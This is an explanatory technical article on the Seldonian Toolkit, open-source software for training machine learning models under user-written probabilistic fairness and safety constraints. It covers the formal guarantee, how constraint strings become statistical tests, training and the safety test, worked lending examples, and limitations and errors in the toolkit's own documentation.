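# The Seldonian Toolkit: open-source software for machine learning with safety and fairness guarantees

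## What the toolkit is and what guarantee it aims to give

The Seldonian Toolkit is a set of Python libraries, with a browser interface and tutorials, for training machine learning models that have to stay within limits the user chooses. Philip Thomas's research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and its collaborators released it in 2022 and 2023. The models are ordinary statistical ones. A program adjusts a model's numerical weights to fit past data, and someone then uses the model to make predictions or decisions about new cases. The toolkit adds a statistical test between training and use, and withholds any model that fails.

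A lender may want to predict which applicants are bad credit risks without flagging men and women at very different rates. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* works through this case with German credit records for 1,000 people. The lender supplies the records, including each person's sex and credit rating, and picks a type of model, here logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no predictions. The tutorial requires that the share of men the model rates high-risk, divided by the share of women, be at least 0.9, and that the inverse ratio also be at least 0.9. If the model flags 30% of men, for example, it may flag between 27% and about 33% of women. The lender also sets a tolerance for failure, which is 0.05 in the tutorial. The toolkit then returns either a list of model weights or the text "NSF", short for No Solution Found.

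Hiding the applicant's sex from the model is not enough to prevent unfair treatment. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* explains that sex and race correlate with zip code, income, university and many other variables, so a model can treat two groups differently even when the column that separates them is left out of its data. Training for accuracy alone does not help either, because the most accurate model is rarely the one that best meets a fairness rule.

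### A promise about the algorithm

The lender can't check a model against every future applicant, only against a sample, and a model can look fair on a sample by luck. *The Seldonian Toolkit* compares this to a clinical trial of a new treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more patients survive under the new treatment, it may be better, or the trial may have happened to enroll people who would have lived anyway. A bigger trial makes luck a less likely explanation but never rules it out. So a Seldonian algorithm offers its guarantee with a high probability that the user chooses, rather than with certainty.

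Formally, a learning algorithm *a* is Seldonian if, for every constraint *i* from 1 to *n*,

Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

*D* is the dataset. The definition treats it as random because the lender could have got a different 1,000 people from the same population. *D* also includes any random numbers that the algorithm uses, so it is the only source of chance in the formula. The algorithm takes in *D* and returns *a(D)*, an element θ of the set Θ of possible outputs. For a credit model, θ is the list of weights. For reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns a rule for choosing actions, θ contains the weights of that rule.

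The function gᵢ assigns each θ a number, which is above zero exactly when the model breaks constraint *i*. For the sepsis treatment, g(θ) could be the probability of survival under current practice minus the probability of survival under θ, so a positive value means patients are less likely to survive under the new treatment. For loans, it could be the gap between two groups' false positive rates (how often the model wrongly predicts that a good borrower will default), minus the largest gap ε the user will accept. The last symbol, δᵢ, is the highest acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks constraint *i*. The toolkit's documentation calls δ the "confidence level", although a smaller δ means more confidence.

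The probability is over datasets. If a thousand lenders each had a separate sample of borrowers from the same population and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, the definition would allow an average of up to 50 of them to end up with a model that violates the constraint. Those models would violate it for as long as they stayed in use. The guarantee does not mean that a given model treats 95% of applicants fairly.

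The value of g describes the model's behavior on new data, not on the lender's own records. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C*, an introductory exercise with a straight-line model, stresses this point about the constraints. The true value of g is therefore unknown, and the software has to estimate it, with a margin for error, from the sample it has. If a user writes several constraints, the formula bounds each one's chance of failure separately. On the definition alone, the chance that at least one of them fails could be as large as the sum of the δs.

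Designers usually set a goal for the algorithm, which is to find the θ that maximizes some objective *f*, such as accuracy. An earlier tutorial from the University of Massachusetts group instead sets a goal for the designer, which is to find, out of all possible algorithms, the *a* that maximizes *f(a)* while satisfying the inequality above for every *i*. The constraint applies to the algorithm itself, whatever data it is given. The practical motive is that users of machine learning are often experts in medicine or lending and not in statistics. On its older site, *AI Safety*, the group argues that when a model behaves undesirably, people should ask how the algorithm's designer could have let the user prevent it, and not what the user did wrong.

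### No Solution Found

Because users define misbehavior themselves, they can set requirements that are impossible to meet. Thomas and colleagues found an example while predicting university students' grades. With the data they had, any predictor had to either give one sex higher predictions on average, or overpredict for one sex and underpredict for the other, so no model could satisfy a user who forbade both. A user might also ask for more confidence than the data can support, such as 99.9% confidence from a few dozen records.

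An algorithm that had to return a model in every case could not provide the guarantee here. The definition therefore adds a special element, No Solution Found (NSF), to Θ and sets g(NSF) = 0, so that returning no model always counts as safe.

Allowing an algorithm to return NSF ("No Solution Found") makes the guarantee possible but also weakens it. An algorithm that returned NSF on every dataset would meet the definition and be useless. The inequality also limits only how often a run ends in a bad model, not the share of bad models among those returned. For example, an algorithm that returns NSF on 90% of datasets, a good model on 5% and a bad model on 5% satisfies δ = 0.05, yet half of the models that users receive are bad.

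NSF makes most sense when there is an existing system to fall back on. A lender can go on approving loans the old way, and an insulin pump can keep its present settings. The constraint itself can also refer to the existing system, as in an example from Hoag, Kostas and colleagues' *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), where a pump update must not cause more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar than the version it replaces. Someone building a system from nothing has no such fallback, and *Seldonian Toolkit* concedes that Seldonian algorithms may not be appropriate there. NSF is also safe only by definition, since a lender whose old procedure discriminates will go on discriminating.

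The toolkit's "NSF" output does not currently indicate whether there were too few data or the constraints were contradictory, so the natural reaction is to change a setting and try again. That is risky because the guarantee covers a single run. After *k* runs, the probability of having produced at least one bad model can reach *k*δ (or 1, if that is smaller). If each run uses fresh, independent data, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. For δ = 0.1 and two runs, these limits are 20% and 19%. The toolkit overview explains this problem and compares it to testing a drug for one effect after another until something turns up. Yet Tutorial D suggests that users who get NSF try more training iterations or different learning rates. A lender who follows that advice and tests each new attempt on the same held-out records can no longer rely on the δ originally chosen.

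Other conditions apply even to a single run. The lender's future applicants must come from the same population as the past ones. A model that passed its test on data from Los Angeles may be unfair in New York. Members of the group have published methods for handling such shifts and for resisting tampering, but the overview lists both as absent from the toolkit. An adversary who can corrupt even a few data points may be able to make the result very unsafe. The software also tests only the safety and fairness requirements that the user specifies.

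### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian

Whether an algorithm is fully Seldonian depends on the statistical method its safety test uses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, and it requires only that the measured quantity lie between known bounds. Student's *t*-test usually gives a tighter limit from the same data, but it assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is close to true for large samples but can be wrong for small ones. The group calls an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but possibly false assumption like this. It has favored such algorithms in its teaching since the earlier tutorials because it considers them more practical and says they need less data.

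Tutorials C and D both use the *t*-test, and the authors note in each that the result is technically quasi-Seldonian. On the Seldonian Toolkit's *Coming soon* page, they listed Hoeffding's inequality first among the features planned for spring 2023 and explained that it would let the software run true Seldonian algorithms. The toolkit's *Changelog* has no entry for it. Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit as "provably guaranteeing" the user's requirements, but the guarantee is probabilistic, and with the *t*-test the probability is approximate.

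### Origins and parts

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Andrew Barto, Stephen Giguere, Yuriy Brun and Emma Brunskill, introduced Seldonian algorithms. They are named after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey absolute laws. The first forbids them to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. A machine that followed this law literally could never act, because it could never be certain of the consequences. Hoag and colleagues explain in a footnote that Seldon lives in a world where the laws fail for this reason, and that he works on a problem that requires reasoning with probabilities.

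The 2019 authors wrote their own algorithms for each demonstration. For one set of grade predictions, the user typed an equation describing unfairness, while for an insulin pump the user only had to label past blood-sugar records as acceptable or not. The group then posted step-by-step tutorials on its older site that taught readers to program a simple quasi-Seldonian algorithm but didn't cover how to interpret typed constraints. The University of Massachusetts' *Code* page still lists a proper software library as "Coming Soon", "hopefully January", but the library has since been released on a new site as the toolkit.

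The toolkit's core is the Engine, which takes the data, the model type and the constraints, trains a model and tests it. It handles regression (predicting a number), classification (predicting a category) and reinforcement learning from data already collected. The Experiments library runs the Engine many times on varying amounts of data and plots how good the models are, how often the algorithm returns one, and how often a returned model breaks a constraint. A lender can use it to estimate how much data it needs to meet a given requirement, or to compare the result with a model trained without constraints.

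The browser interface is for people who would rather not write the constraint as text. It runs on the user's own computer and offers five ready-made fairness definitions, as well as blocks that the user drags together. It does less than its developers had planned. On the project's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, they promised future versions that would train and evaluate models without any programming. Beginners start with seven tutorials, labeled A to G.

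Austin Hoag and colleagues presented the toolkit in a short demonstration paper at the 2023 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Hoag, the first author, worked at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university research on risks to humanity's survival. James Kostas, Castro da Silva, Thomas and Brun were at the University of Massachusetts. Three grants from the US National Science Foundation and a gift from the Berkeley initiative funded the work.

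### Releases and upkeep

The first version of the Experiments library dates from 21 July 2022, according to the release list on piwheels' *seldonian-experiments* page, but the developers count September 2022 as the toolkit's first alpha release. Before that, the Engine's page on the Python Package Index, PyPI's *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, carried a warning that the code was "not yet suitable for public use". New versions of the Experiments library came out often until late July 2023. The next came out in November, and version 0.2.5 on 14 January 2024. Version 0.8.11 of the Engine was out by 8 January, when the package tracker Libraries.io last updated its entry, *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*.

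The version numbers end with those two releases, which Gentoo Linux package listings still showed more than two years later (*dev-python/seldonian-experiments* in March 2026 and *dev-python/seldonian-engine* in June 2026). The developers define any version beginning with 0 as a pre-release on PyPI, so the toolkit never formally left that stage. The license field is blank in both Gentoo listings, so a company that wants to build on the code should first check the terms in the GitHub repositories.

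The documentation is also out of date. It still presents plans for spring 2023 as upcoming. In the installation guide, *Tutorial B*, the developers report testing the toolkit on Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10 and promise support for 3.11 "soon". Python's maintainers had scheduled the end of support for 3.10, the newest of the three tested versions, for October 2026. There may be unreleased changes on GitHub, but this evidence suggests that the toolkit in 2026 is research software that its developers stopped actively releasing in January 2024. New users can expect to do some of the upkeep themselves.

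## How a written constraint becomes a statistical test

To use the toolkit, the lender writes a rule about men and women as one line of text, called the constraint string, and chooses a value of δ. The toolkit turns the string into the function g and uses g and δ to build the test. Few lenders could program g themselves, let alone a valid statistical bound on it.

### Writing the constraint

A constraint string is an arithmetic expression. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview of the Engine, it can contain the operators `+`, `-`, `*` and `/`, the functions `min`, `max`, `abs` (absolute value) and `exp` (exponential), and constants such as 4 or 0.239. It can also contain measure functions, which are names for statistics that the Engine calculates from data. The available names depend on the problem. Regression has `Mean_Squared_Error`, the average squared difference between predicted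 and true values. Classification has `PR`, the positive rate (how often the model predicts the "yes" class), as well as the true positive, false positive and false negative rates (`TPR`, `FPR` and `FNR`). Reinforcement learning has `J_pi_new`, the expected performance of the new rule for choosing actions.

The string may contain at most one inequality sign, `<=` or `>=`. Without a sign, the Engine constrains the expression to be at most zero, so `Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0`, `4.0 >= Mean_Squared_Error` and `Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0` all mean the same thing. Two signs, or a bare `<`, `>` or `=`, cause an error.

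A vertical bar restricts a measure function to a group. The user puts column names in square brackets after the bar and parentheses around the whole term. Each column must hold ones and zeros, and the user must declare it as a sensitive attribute. Several columns together mean "and". There is no "or" or "not", so a user who needs one has to add a column for it. Groups work only for regression and classification. Four examples show the range:

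- `0.88 <= TPR`: the model must recognize at least 88% of the true positives.
- `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`: the positive rates of men and women may differ by at most 15 percentage points. This rule is called demographic parity.
- `0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M]))`: each sex's positive rate must be at least 80% of the other's. This is the disparate impact rule, which Tutorial D uses with a stricter limit of 0.9.
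- `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2`: among women of race class 1 whose true label is negative, the model may wrongly predict a positive for at most 20%.

Users can also build the same expressions in the browser instead of typing them. As the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* explains, they upload a data file, name its columns and drag blocks (measure functions, operators, mathematical functions and constants) into a constraint area. For demographic parity, the user drops an `abs` block, drags `PR`, a minus sign and another `PR` into it, and clicks on each `PR` to choose a group from a menu. The user then completes the expression with another minus sign and the constant 0.15. The result is g itself, with the limit already subtracted, because there is no block for an inequality sign. The user then types δ into a box and submits the form, and the interface saves a file that the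 Engine can run.

The ready-made fairness definitions fill in a whole expression, but constants can't be edited once they are in place. A lender who wants 0.9 in the disparate impact rule has to delete the preset 0.8 block and drag in a new one.

### From text to a tree

The first Seldonian algorithms could not have handled most of these strings. They required g to be a single average of something the software could calculate for each record, minus a limit. An error rate fits that form. Giguere (2021) explains in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* that, for a difference between men and women, the software could pair each man with a random woman and average the differences, but this wastes a lot of data. No similar method existed for the ratios in the disparate impact rule.

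The software puts a confidence interval around each simple quantity in the expression, then calculates what those intervals imply for g. *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on the UMass group's older site, credits Stephen Giguere with this solution, which the group also described in a 2019 paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In Giguere's original version, users could write their own conditional averages of labels and predictions. The toolkit instead provides named measure functions, which are easier to use but cover less.

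The Engine moves everything in the demographic parity string to one side, which gives g = |PR for men − PR for women| − 0.15, and turns the expression into a parse tree. The subtraction of 0.15 is at the top of the tree, followed by the absolute value and then the subtraction of one rate from the other. The two rates at the bottom are the base nodes, the quantities that the Engine has to estimate from data.

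The test uses only an upper bound on g, so the Engine next works down the tree to determine which bounds it needs on each quantity. For the rule `0.88 <= TPR`, g is 0.88 − TPR, so a lower bound on the true positive rate (TPR) is enough. Demographic parity limits the absolute difference between two groups' positive rates. That difference can be large in either direction, so the Engine needs upper and lower bounds on both rates.

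Then the Engine divides δ. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree* page, each unique base node gets an equal share by default, and a quantity that appears twice gets only one share. With δ = 0.05 and two rates, each interval may miss the true value with probability 0.025, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 0.05, whether or not the errors are related. Users can set the shares by hand, for example to give a small group a bigger share and so a narrower interval. The Engine rescales the shares if they do not add up to δ.

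Finally, the Engine combines the intervals up the tree using interval arithmetic. If *x* is between *a* and *b*, and *y* is between *c* and *d*, then *x* − *y* is between *a* − *d* and *b* − *c*. If an interval spans zero, its absolute value ranges from zero to the larger of its endpoints' absolute values. Each operation has a rule like this, and applying the rules up to the top of the tree gives an upper bound on g. The model passes if that bound is at or below zero.

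Under Giguere's rules for division, as soon as the interval for the denominator includes zero, the interval for the result stretches from minus infinity to infinity. A disparate impact constraint on a tiny group, or on an outcome the model rarely predicts, can therefore end in "No Solution Found" however fair the model is.

Tutorial C of the Seldonian Toolkit shows real output from this process for a model whose mean squared error (MSE) must be at least 1.25 and at most 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The model's MSE on the held-out data was about 1.61. The Engine reported upper bounds of −0.245 on 1.25 − MSE and −0.271 on MSE − 2.0. By these bounds, the true error is between 1.49 and 1.73, so the model passed both tests.

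### A worked example

Suppose a model's positive rate in the held-out data is 0.42 for men and 0.38 for women, and the lender wants the demographic parity rule above with δ = 0.05. The observed gap of 0.04 is well inside the limit of 0.15, but whether the model passes depends on how many people the lender has data on and which formula sets the width of the intervals.

Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within

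w = (b − a) √( ln(2/δⱼ) / 2m )

of the observed one. Here *m* is the number of people in the group, δⱼ is the base node's share of δ, and *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest values that one person can contribute. For a rate these are 0 and 1. With δⱼ = 0.025 and 1,000 people in each group, *w* is 0.047. The men's rate is then between 0.373 and 0.467 and the women's between 0.333 and 0.427. Their difference is between −0.054 and 0.134, and its absolute value between 0 and 0.134. Subtracting 0.15 gives an upper bound on g of −0.016, and the model passes.

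With 500 people in each group, *w* grows to 0.066 and the bound on g becomes +0.022, so the same model with the same observed rates now fails. A sample of 500 people per group is too small to show by this method that the model is fair, but the model may still be fair.

Student's *t*-test uses the spread of the observed values, *s*, in place of the full range from 0 to 1. Its margin is *t* · *s* / √*m*, where *t* is about 2.25 in this example. The spread is greatest when everyone contributes either 0 or 1, and even then the margins with 500 people are only about 0.050 and 0.049.

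| Interval | People per group | Highest plausible gap | Upper bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,000 | 0.134 | −0.016 | Pass |
| Hoeffding | 500 | 0.172 | +0.022 | Fail |
| Student's *t* | 500 | 0.139 | −0.011 | Pass |

At these rates, the lender needs 725 people per group to pass with Hoeffding's inequality and only about 400 with the *t*-test.

The saving depends on the bell-curve assumption, which is very nearly true for 500 people and a rate near 40% but can be badly wrong for rare events in small groups. Suppose an error affects 1% of a group and the held-out data include 50 of its members. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 is affected. If none is, the observed spread is zero and the *t* interval shrinks to the single value 0. The model would then pass a test that limits the error rate to 0.5%, half the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality would still give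 an upper bound of about 20%.

Giguere checked both kinds of interval on ProPublica's data about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Giguere treated the 5,278 records as the whole population, so the true value of g was known, then drew 1,000 random datasets of 1,000 records each and calculated an upper bound on g from each, for five definitions of fairness and δ = 0.05. For every definition and both kinds of interval, at least the required 95% of the bounds were above the true value. The *t* bounds were always closer to the true value. This is good evidence for the *t*-test with samples of that size, but Giguere did not test the small samples where its assumption is weakest.

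### Which interval the toolkit uses

Hoag and colleagues gave Hoeffding's inequality as their example of a bound for the safety test. Their phrase "provably guaranteeing" is accurate for that bound, but not for the *t*-test the tutorials use.

There is no sign that later versions closed the gap. The function index in the *Seldonian Engine documentation* lists a *t*-test bound and an exact interval for proportions, both among the tools for tuning settings, but no function named after Hoeffding. The index does not list the contents of the Engine's general statistics module, so that module could contain an undocumented option. The reference page *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode* gives only the *t*-test as an example of a bounding method.

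A programmer who needs the stronger guarantee can add it by replacing the functions that calculate a base node's bounds. For a rate, the Hoeffding formula takes a line or two of code. Squared error is harder because it has no natural maximum, so the user would first have to confine both labels and predictions to a known range.

### Probabilities or decisions

The Engine almost certainly calculates PR, the positive rate, by averaging the model's predicted probabilities, although the Seldonian Toolkit's developers define it in Tutorial D as the fraction of predictions that are 1. In the same tutorial, they report that a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has a positive rate of 0.5 for every person. Counting yes-or-no decisions would give 0 or 1 for each person. The related functions also use probabilities. The *False_Negative_Rate* entry describes a "probabilistic" mean, and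 the *seldonian.parse_tree.zhat_funcs.vector_Accuracy* entry defines accuracy for one record as the probability of predicting the correct label.

Averaging the probabilities has a practical advantage because a probability changes smoothly as training adjusts the weights, while a decision stays the same and then flips. But most lenders will use a cutoff to turn the probabilities into decisions, and the guarantee does not cover those decisions. In an extreme case, a model gives every man a 51% chance of being a bad risk and every woman 49%. The gap in PR is 0.02, which easily meets the demographic parity rule, but a lender who flags everyone above 50% will flag all the men and none of the women.

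The tested rate would match the real one if the lender flagged each applicant at random with the predicted probability, but few lenders would want to do that. Anyone who deploys a classifier from the toolkit with a cutoff should instead test the decisions themselves, either with a custom measure function that applies the cutoff or with a separate check on data not used in training.

### Why the bound is often too cautious

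The bound on g is valid whenever all the intervals used to compute it are valid, but it can be much higher than necessary because interval arithmetic combines the worst cases for every quantity. In the worked example, the highest plausible gap pairs the top of the men's interval with the bottom of the women's, although both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. A standard test of the difference, at the same 95% confidence and with 500 people per group, would give a highest plausible gap of about 0.10 instead of 0.139.

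When a quantity appears twice, interval arithmetic also treats the two appearances as if they could have different values. Suppose the lender limits the relative gap between the sexes to 0.30. This gap can be written as `((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) / (PR | [M])` or, equivalently, as `1 - (PR | [F]) / (PR | [M])`. With the Hoeffding intervals for 1,000 people, the upper bound on the relative gap is 0.36 for the first version, which fails, and 0.29 for the second, which passes. The first bound is higher because the calculation uses a high rate for men in the numerator and a low one in the denominator. Users can therefore often get tighter bounds by writing each quantity as few times as possible. However, the disparate impact rule uses each rate twice without loosening the bound, because the lowest value of each ratio is one that the two rates could actually produce.

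Longer constraints have looser bounds. Equalized odds, a rule that limits differences in both false positive and false negative rates, has four base nodes, whose margins add up. Splitting δ four ways instead of two widens each Hoeffding interval by only about 8%. The smaller sample matters more, because a false positive rate uses only people whose true label is negative, and halving the number of people widens an interval by 41%. Giguere found that the bounds for equalized odds were loose with both methods.

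### Custom base nodes and unstated harms

A programmer can add a measure function for any average by supplying code that returns one estimate per record. Other quantities need a custom base node, which calculates its own bounds. Giguere's thesis had suggested this for conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. The toolkit now includes such a node for squared error. It looks at the worst 10% of errors, which an acceptable overall average could hide, according to the toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode* page. Another custom node, described on the *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MEDCustomBaseNode* page, brings back the pairing of men and women from the 2019 *Science* paper. A base node can also use a separate dataset, according to the *seldonian.seldonian_algorithm.SeldonianAlgorithm* page. The Engine cannot check whether a custom bound is mathematically sound,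 so an error in that code undermines the guarantee.

Some harms are easy to recognize but hard to put into a formula. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess robot that broke a child's finger, and argue that users should be able to rule out such behavior without defining it mathematically. In reinforcement learning, users can do this by labeling past outcomes, as in the insulin pump demonstration, because they only have to judge what happened. In regression there are infinitely many possible predictions, so the user still has to supply a rule for labeling them.

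None of these methods covers a harm that nobody writes down or labels. If a lender requires only demographic parity between men and women, the constraint doesn't cover age, or women of a particular race. It also doesn't determine which women the model should flag, so a model could close the gap by rating reliable female borrowers as high-risk and still pass the test.

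## How the engine trains and tests a model, and which models it accepts

A parse tree can test a model but can't train one. The Engine trains one on part of the lender's data and then tests it on the rest.

### Setting up a run

Each run starts from a spec object, a Python object that contains the dataset, the type of model, the parse trees with their values of δ, the loss function to minimize and the training settings. The lender's data file has one row of numbers per applicant and no column names, which go in a separate file. Only one column can be the label to predict. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview of the Engine, users should give the Engine all their data, because it splits the data itself.

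The engine trains the model on the candidate data and uses the safety data only for the final test. In the Seldonian Toolkit's Tutorial C, 400 of the 1,000 records are candidate data. The group's older code used the same 40/60 split. UMass' *Safety Test* calls that choice arbitrary and the best split an open question. A larger share of safety data makes the test's intervals narrower but usually makes the model worse, because fewer records are left for training.

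The Engine does not shuffle the records before it splits them. A lender whose file is sorted by date or by sex has to shuffle it first, or the Engine will train on one population and test on another.

### Predicting the test

The training step is called candidate selection. If it looked only for the most accurate model, that model would often fail the safety test and the lender would get NSF. So it looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass. For a constraint g that is a single average, UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* gives the predicted upper bound as

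ĝ(θ) = x̄ + 2 · *t* · *s* / √*m*.

Here x̄ and *s* are the average and the spread of the estimates of g on the candidate data, but *m* is the number of safety records, and *t* also depends on *m*. The prediction has to use the number of safety records because the width of the real test's interval will depend on it. With 400 candidate and 600 safety records, setting *m* to 400 would make the predicted margin about 22% too wide.

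The factor of 2 corrects for overfitting. The search compares many models on the same candidate data and favors those that look good there, partly by luck, so the models it favors tend to do worse on new data. The group calls the doubling "a hack". In the toolkit, each base node has its own inflation factors. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's reference page, these widen the node's bounds only during candidate selection.

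This caution can reduce accuracy or rule out models that would pass the safety test. For example, suppose the demographic parity rule from the worked example has a limit of 0.15 and δ = 0.05, and positive rates are near 40%. With 1,000 people per group in the safety data, the *t*-test passes a model whose observed gap is up to about 0.08. With doubled margins, candidate selection would accept a gap of only about 0.01, so the lender could lose accuracy by making the rates more equal than the test requires. With 500 people per group, the doubled margins add up to more than 0.15, so candidate selection would predict failure even for a model with identical rates, although the real test would pass a gap of 0.05.

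### Searching for the weights

The Engine can search in two ways. The first is gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers a target function. The target here is the Lagrangian

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ ĝᵢ(θ),

where f is the loss (such as mean squared error), ĝᵢ is the predicted upper bound for constraint *i*, and λᵢ is a penalty weight known as a Lagrange multiplier. At each step the Engine moves θ in the direction that lowers L and each λᵢ in the direction that raises it. The slope of L with respect to λᵢ is simply ĝᵢ. The penalty therefore grows for as long as the Engine predicts that the model will fail, and shrinks once it predicts a pass.

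When accuracy and fairness conflict, this back-and-forth can make the weights swing across the boundary between passing and failing. The Engine uses Adam, a version of gradient descent with momentum that damps the swings by averaging recent steps. The toolkit's developers report that this helped in every problem they had tried.

Among all the sets of weights it tried that met every predicted bound, the Engine picks the one with the lowest loss, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.optimizers.gradient_descent.gradient_descent_adam* page. If the calculation produces an infinite or undefined number, candidate selection returns NSF. Otherwise, it sends a model to the safety test, even if that model is unlikely to pass.

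The second way uses a barrier function, which needs no gradients. UMass' *Candidate Selection* shows a simple version that maximizes a score. A model that the algorithm predicts will pass gets its normal accuracy score. Any other model gets −100,000 minus the sum of the predicted bounds that are above zero. The large constant ranks these models below every model predicted to pass, and the sum guides the search toward models predicted to fail by less. The toolkit offers five general-purpose optimizers for this search, including Powell's method and CMA-ES, which samples random candidates and shifts later samples toward the best ones.

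### The safety test

The Engine then recalculates the bounds on the safety data, without the inflation factors. If the model passes on every constraint, the Engine returns `True` and the model's weights. Otherwise it returns `False` and "NSF".

The guarantee comes entirely from this last step. If a model was chosen without using the safety data, those records are a fresh random sample, and the bound is valid as it would be for any fixed model. If the safety data did influence the training, the model could fit chance patterns in them, and the test would be too easy to pass. As long as the safety data are kept separate, the training method doesn't matter, even if it worked against the constraint. The function that runs the safety test therefore also accepts weights from outside the Engine, so a lender can use it to check a model from another source.

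Tutorial C shows the whole process on artificial data. The label *y* equals *x* plus random noise, so the most accurate line has a slope of 1 and a mean squared error of 1.0. One of the two constraints deliberately rules out that line by requiring an error of at least 1.25. After 200 rounds of training, the Engine returned a line whose slope and intercept were both about 0.17. Its error was 1.56 on the candidate data and 1.61 on the safety data. Its true error, calculated from the known rule behind the data, is about 1.71, which is within the permitted range of 1.25 to 2.0 but well above the lower limit. Inflated bounds could explain most of that gap, since a doubled margin would rule out any candidate-data error below about 1.48.

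### Which models the Engine accepts

In September 2022 the Engine handled regression, classification into two categories, and offline reinforcement learning, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Version alpha* page. In 2023, Hoag and colleagues wrote that it could use any parametric model, including deep neural networks, and that it worked with the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy, scikit-learn and PyTorch. They were still working on support for TensorFlow, another neural network library. The toolkit's undated changelog lists TensorFlow support and classification into more than two categories among the additions since the first alpha.

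Candidate selection works by adjusting a parametric model's fixed list of weights. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, has no such list because the size of the trees depends on the data. A support vector machine in its common form also lacks one, because it keeps some training records as part of the model. The Seldonian Toolkit's home page still gives the lack of a fixed list as the reason the toolkit supports neither.

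The home page is out of date on random forests. The first changelog entry lists the addition of decision trees and random forests "with leaf probability tuning". A Seldonian Toolkit reference page explains the method for a single tree. Scikit-learn builds an ordinary decision tree, and the Engine then changes only the probabilities at its leaves, where the tree makes its predictions. Because the tree has stopped growing, the number of probabilities is fixed, and the Engine can adjust them like any other weights. The changelog has no similar entry for support vector machines.

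In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The toolkit includes a few standard policies, and programmers can write their own. The data file has one row per step, with the observation, the action, the reward and the old policy's probability of choosing that action.

### Constraining only the last layer

Training a large neural network is slow, and constraints make it slower. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* suggests training the whole network in the normal way, then applying the constraint only to a new final layer. The early layers of an image network detect general features such as edges, which probably don't need to change to make the output fair.

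They tried this on UTKFace, a public collection of face photographs, with a network that predicts whether a face is male or female. The constraint was that accuracy for each sex must be at least 80% of accuracy for the other, with δ = 0.05. This is a loose rule, since it would allow 95% accuracy for men and 76% for women. The method has four steps:

1. Split the 23,700 images in half and train the full network, without constraints, on the candidate half only. It classified 86% of the safety half correctly.
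2. Remove the last layer and run all the images through the rest of the network, which turns each image into 256 numbers.
3. Give those numbers to the Engine as its dataset, in the same order and with the same split.
4. Train a new last layer from scratch under the constraint.

The fourth step took less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the model passed the safety test. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on gender bias in facial recognition, the developers had trained the whole network under the same constraint, using a graphics processor and 40 passes through the candidate data, and that model also passed.

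Tutorial J still concludes that the shortcut performs as well as constraining the full network, but the developers have withdrawn the plots behind that claim. The plots compared the methods at equal amounts of data, but those amounts excluded the many images already used to train the shortcut's early layers. The tutorial therefore shows that the shortcut is fast and can pass the test, but not how much accuracy it loses. The developers also warn that in other networks the last layer may be too small to satisfy the constraint.

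Tutorial J also says the new layer has 256 parameters, or 0.2% of the network's 147,682. But a layer that turns 256 numbers into two outputs has 514 parameters (512 weights and two offsets), or 0.35%.

A more serious problem is that the printed code leaves the early layers in training mode when it computes the 256 numbers. In that mode, the network rescales each image's features using the other images in its batch of 100. A deployed system that handled one photograph at a time would compute different features from the ones that passed the test. Switching the network to evaluation mode before computing the numbers would avoid this.

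People who start from a network someone else trained need safety data that the network has never seen. Otherwise the guarantee does not hold, even if they train the last layer correctly.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment applies the same steps to reinforcement learning. People with type 1 diabetes often inject insulin before a meal. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does long-term damage, and too much can cause hypoglycemia, a dangerous low. A common formula for the dose is

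dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF,

where CR and CF are two numbers that a doctor adjusts for each patient. The doctor in the example starts with a range for each number, CR from 5 to 15 and CF from 15 to 25. On a chart these ranges form a square. Each day the old policy picks a random point in the square and uses that CR and CF all day. The Engine looks for a smaller square inside it, with a third of the area, that gives better results. The developers first let the algorithm choose the size of the new region as well, but it shrank the region until it contained only a few days of data.

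The patient is adult#008 in simglucose, an open-source simulator with 30 virtual patients. Many of these patients reach physically impossible blood sugar levels within hours at any reasonable setting. The developers picked adult#008 because this patient was more stable. They write in their summary that the approach also works for the simulator's other patients, but they show no results for them.

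The reward is zero when blood sugar is at the target of 108 mg/dL and negative otherwise. Above the target, the penalty grows with the square of the distance. Below it, the penalty is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ times the fifth power of the distance, which comes to about 29 at 36 mg/dL, the lowest level the simulation allows. The code includes the fifth power, but the printed formula leaves it out. The formula as printed gives a penalty of about 0.000001 at 36 mg/dL, which would do almost nothing to steer the algorithm away from hypoglycemia.

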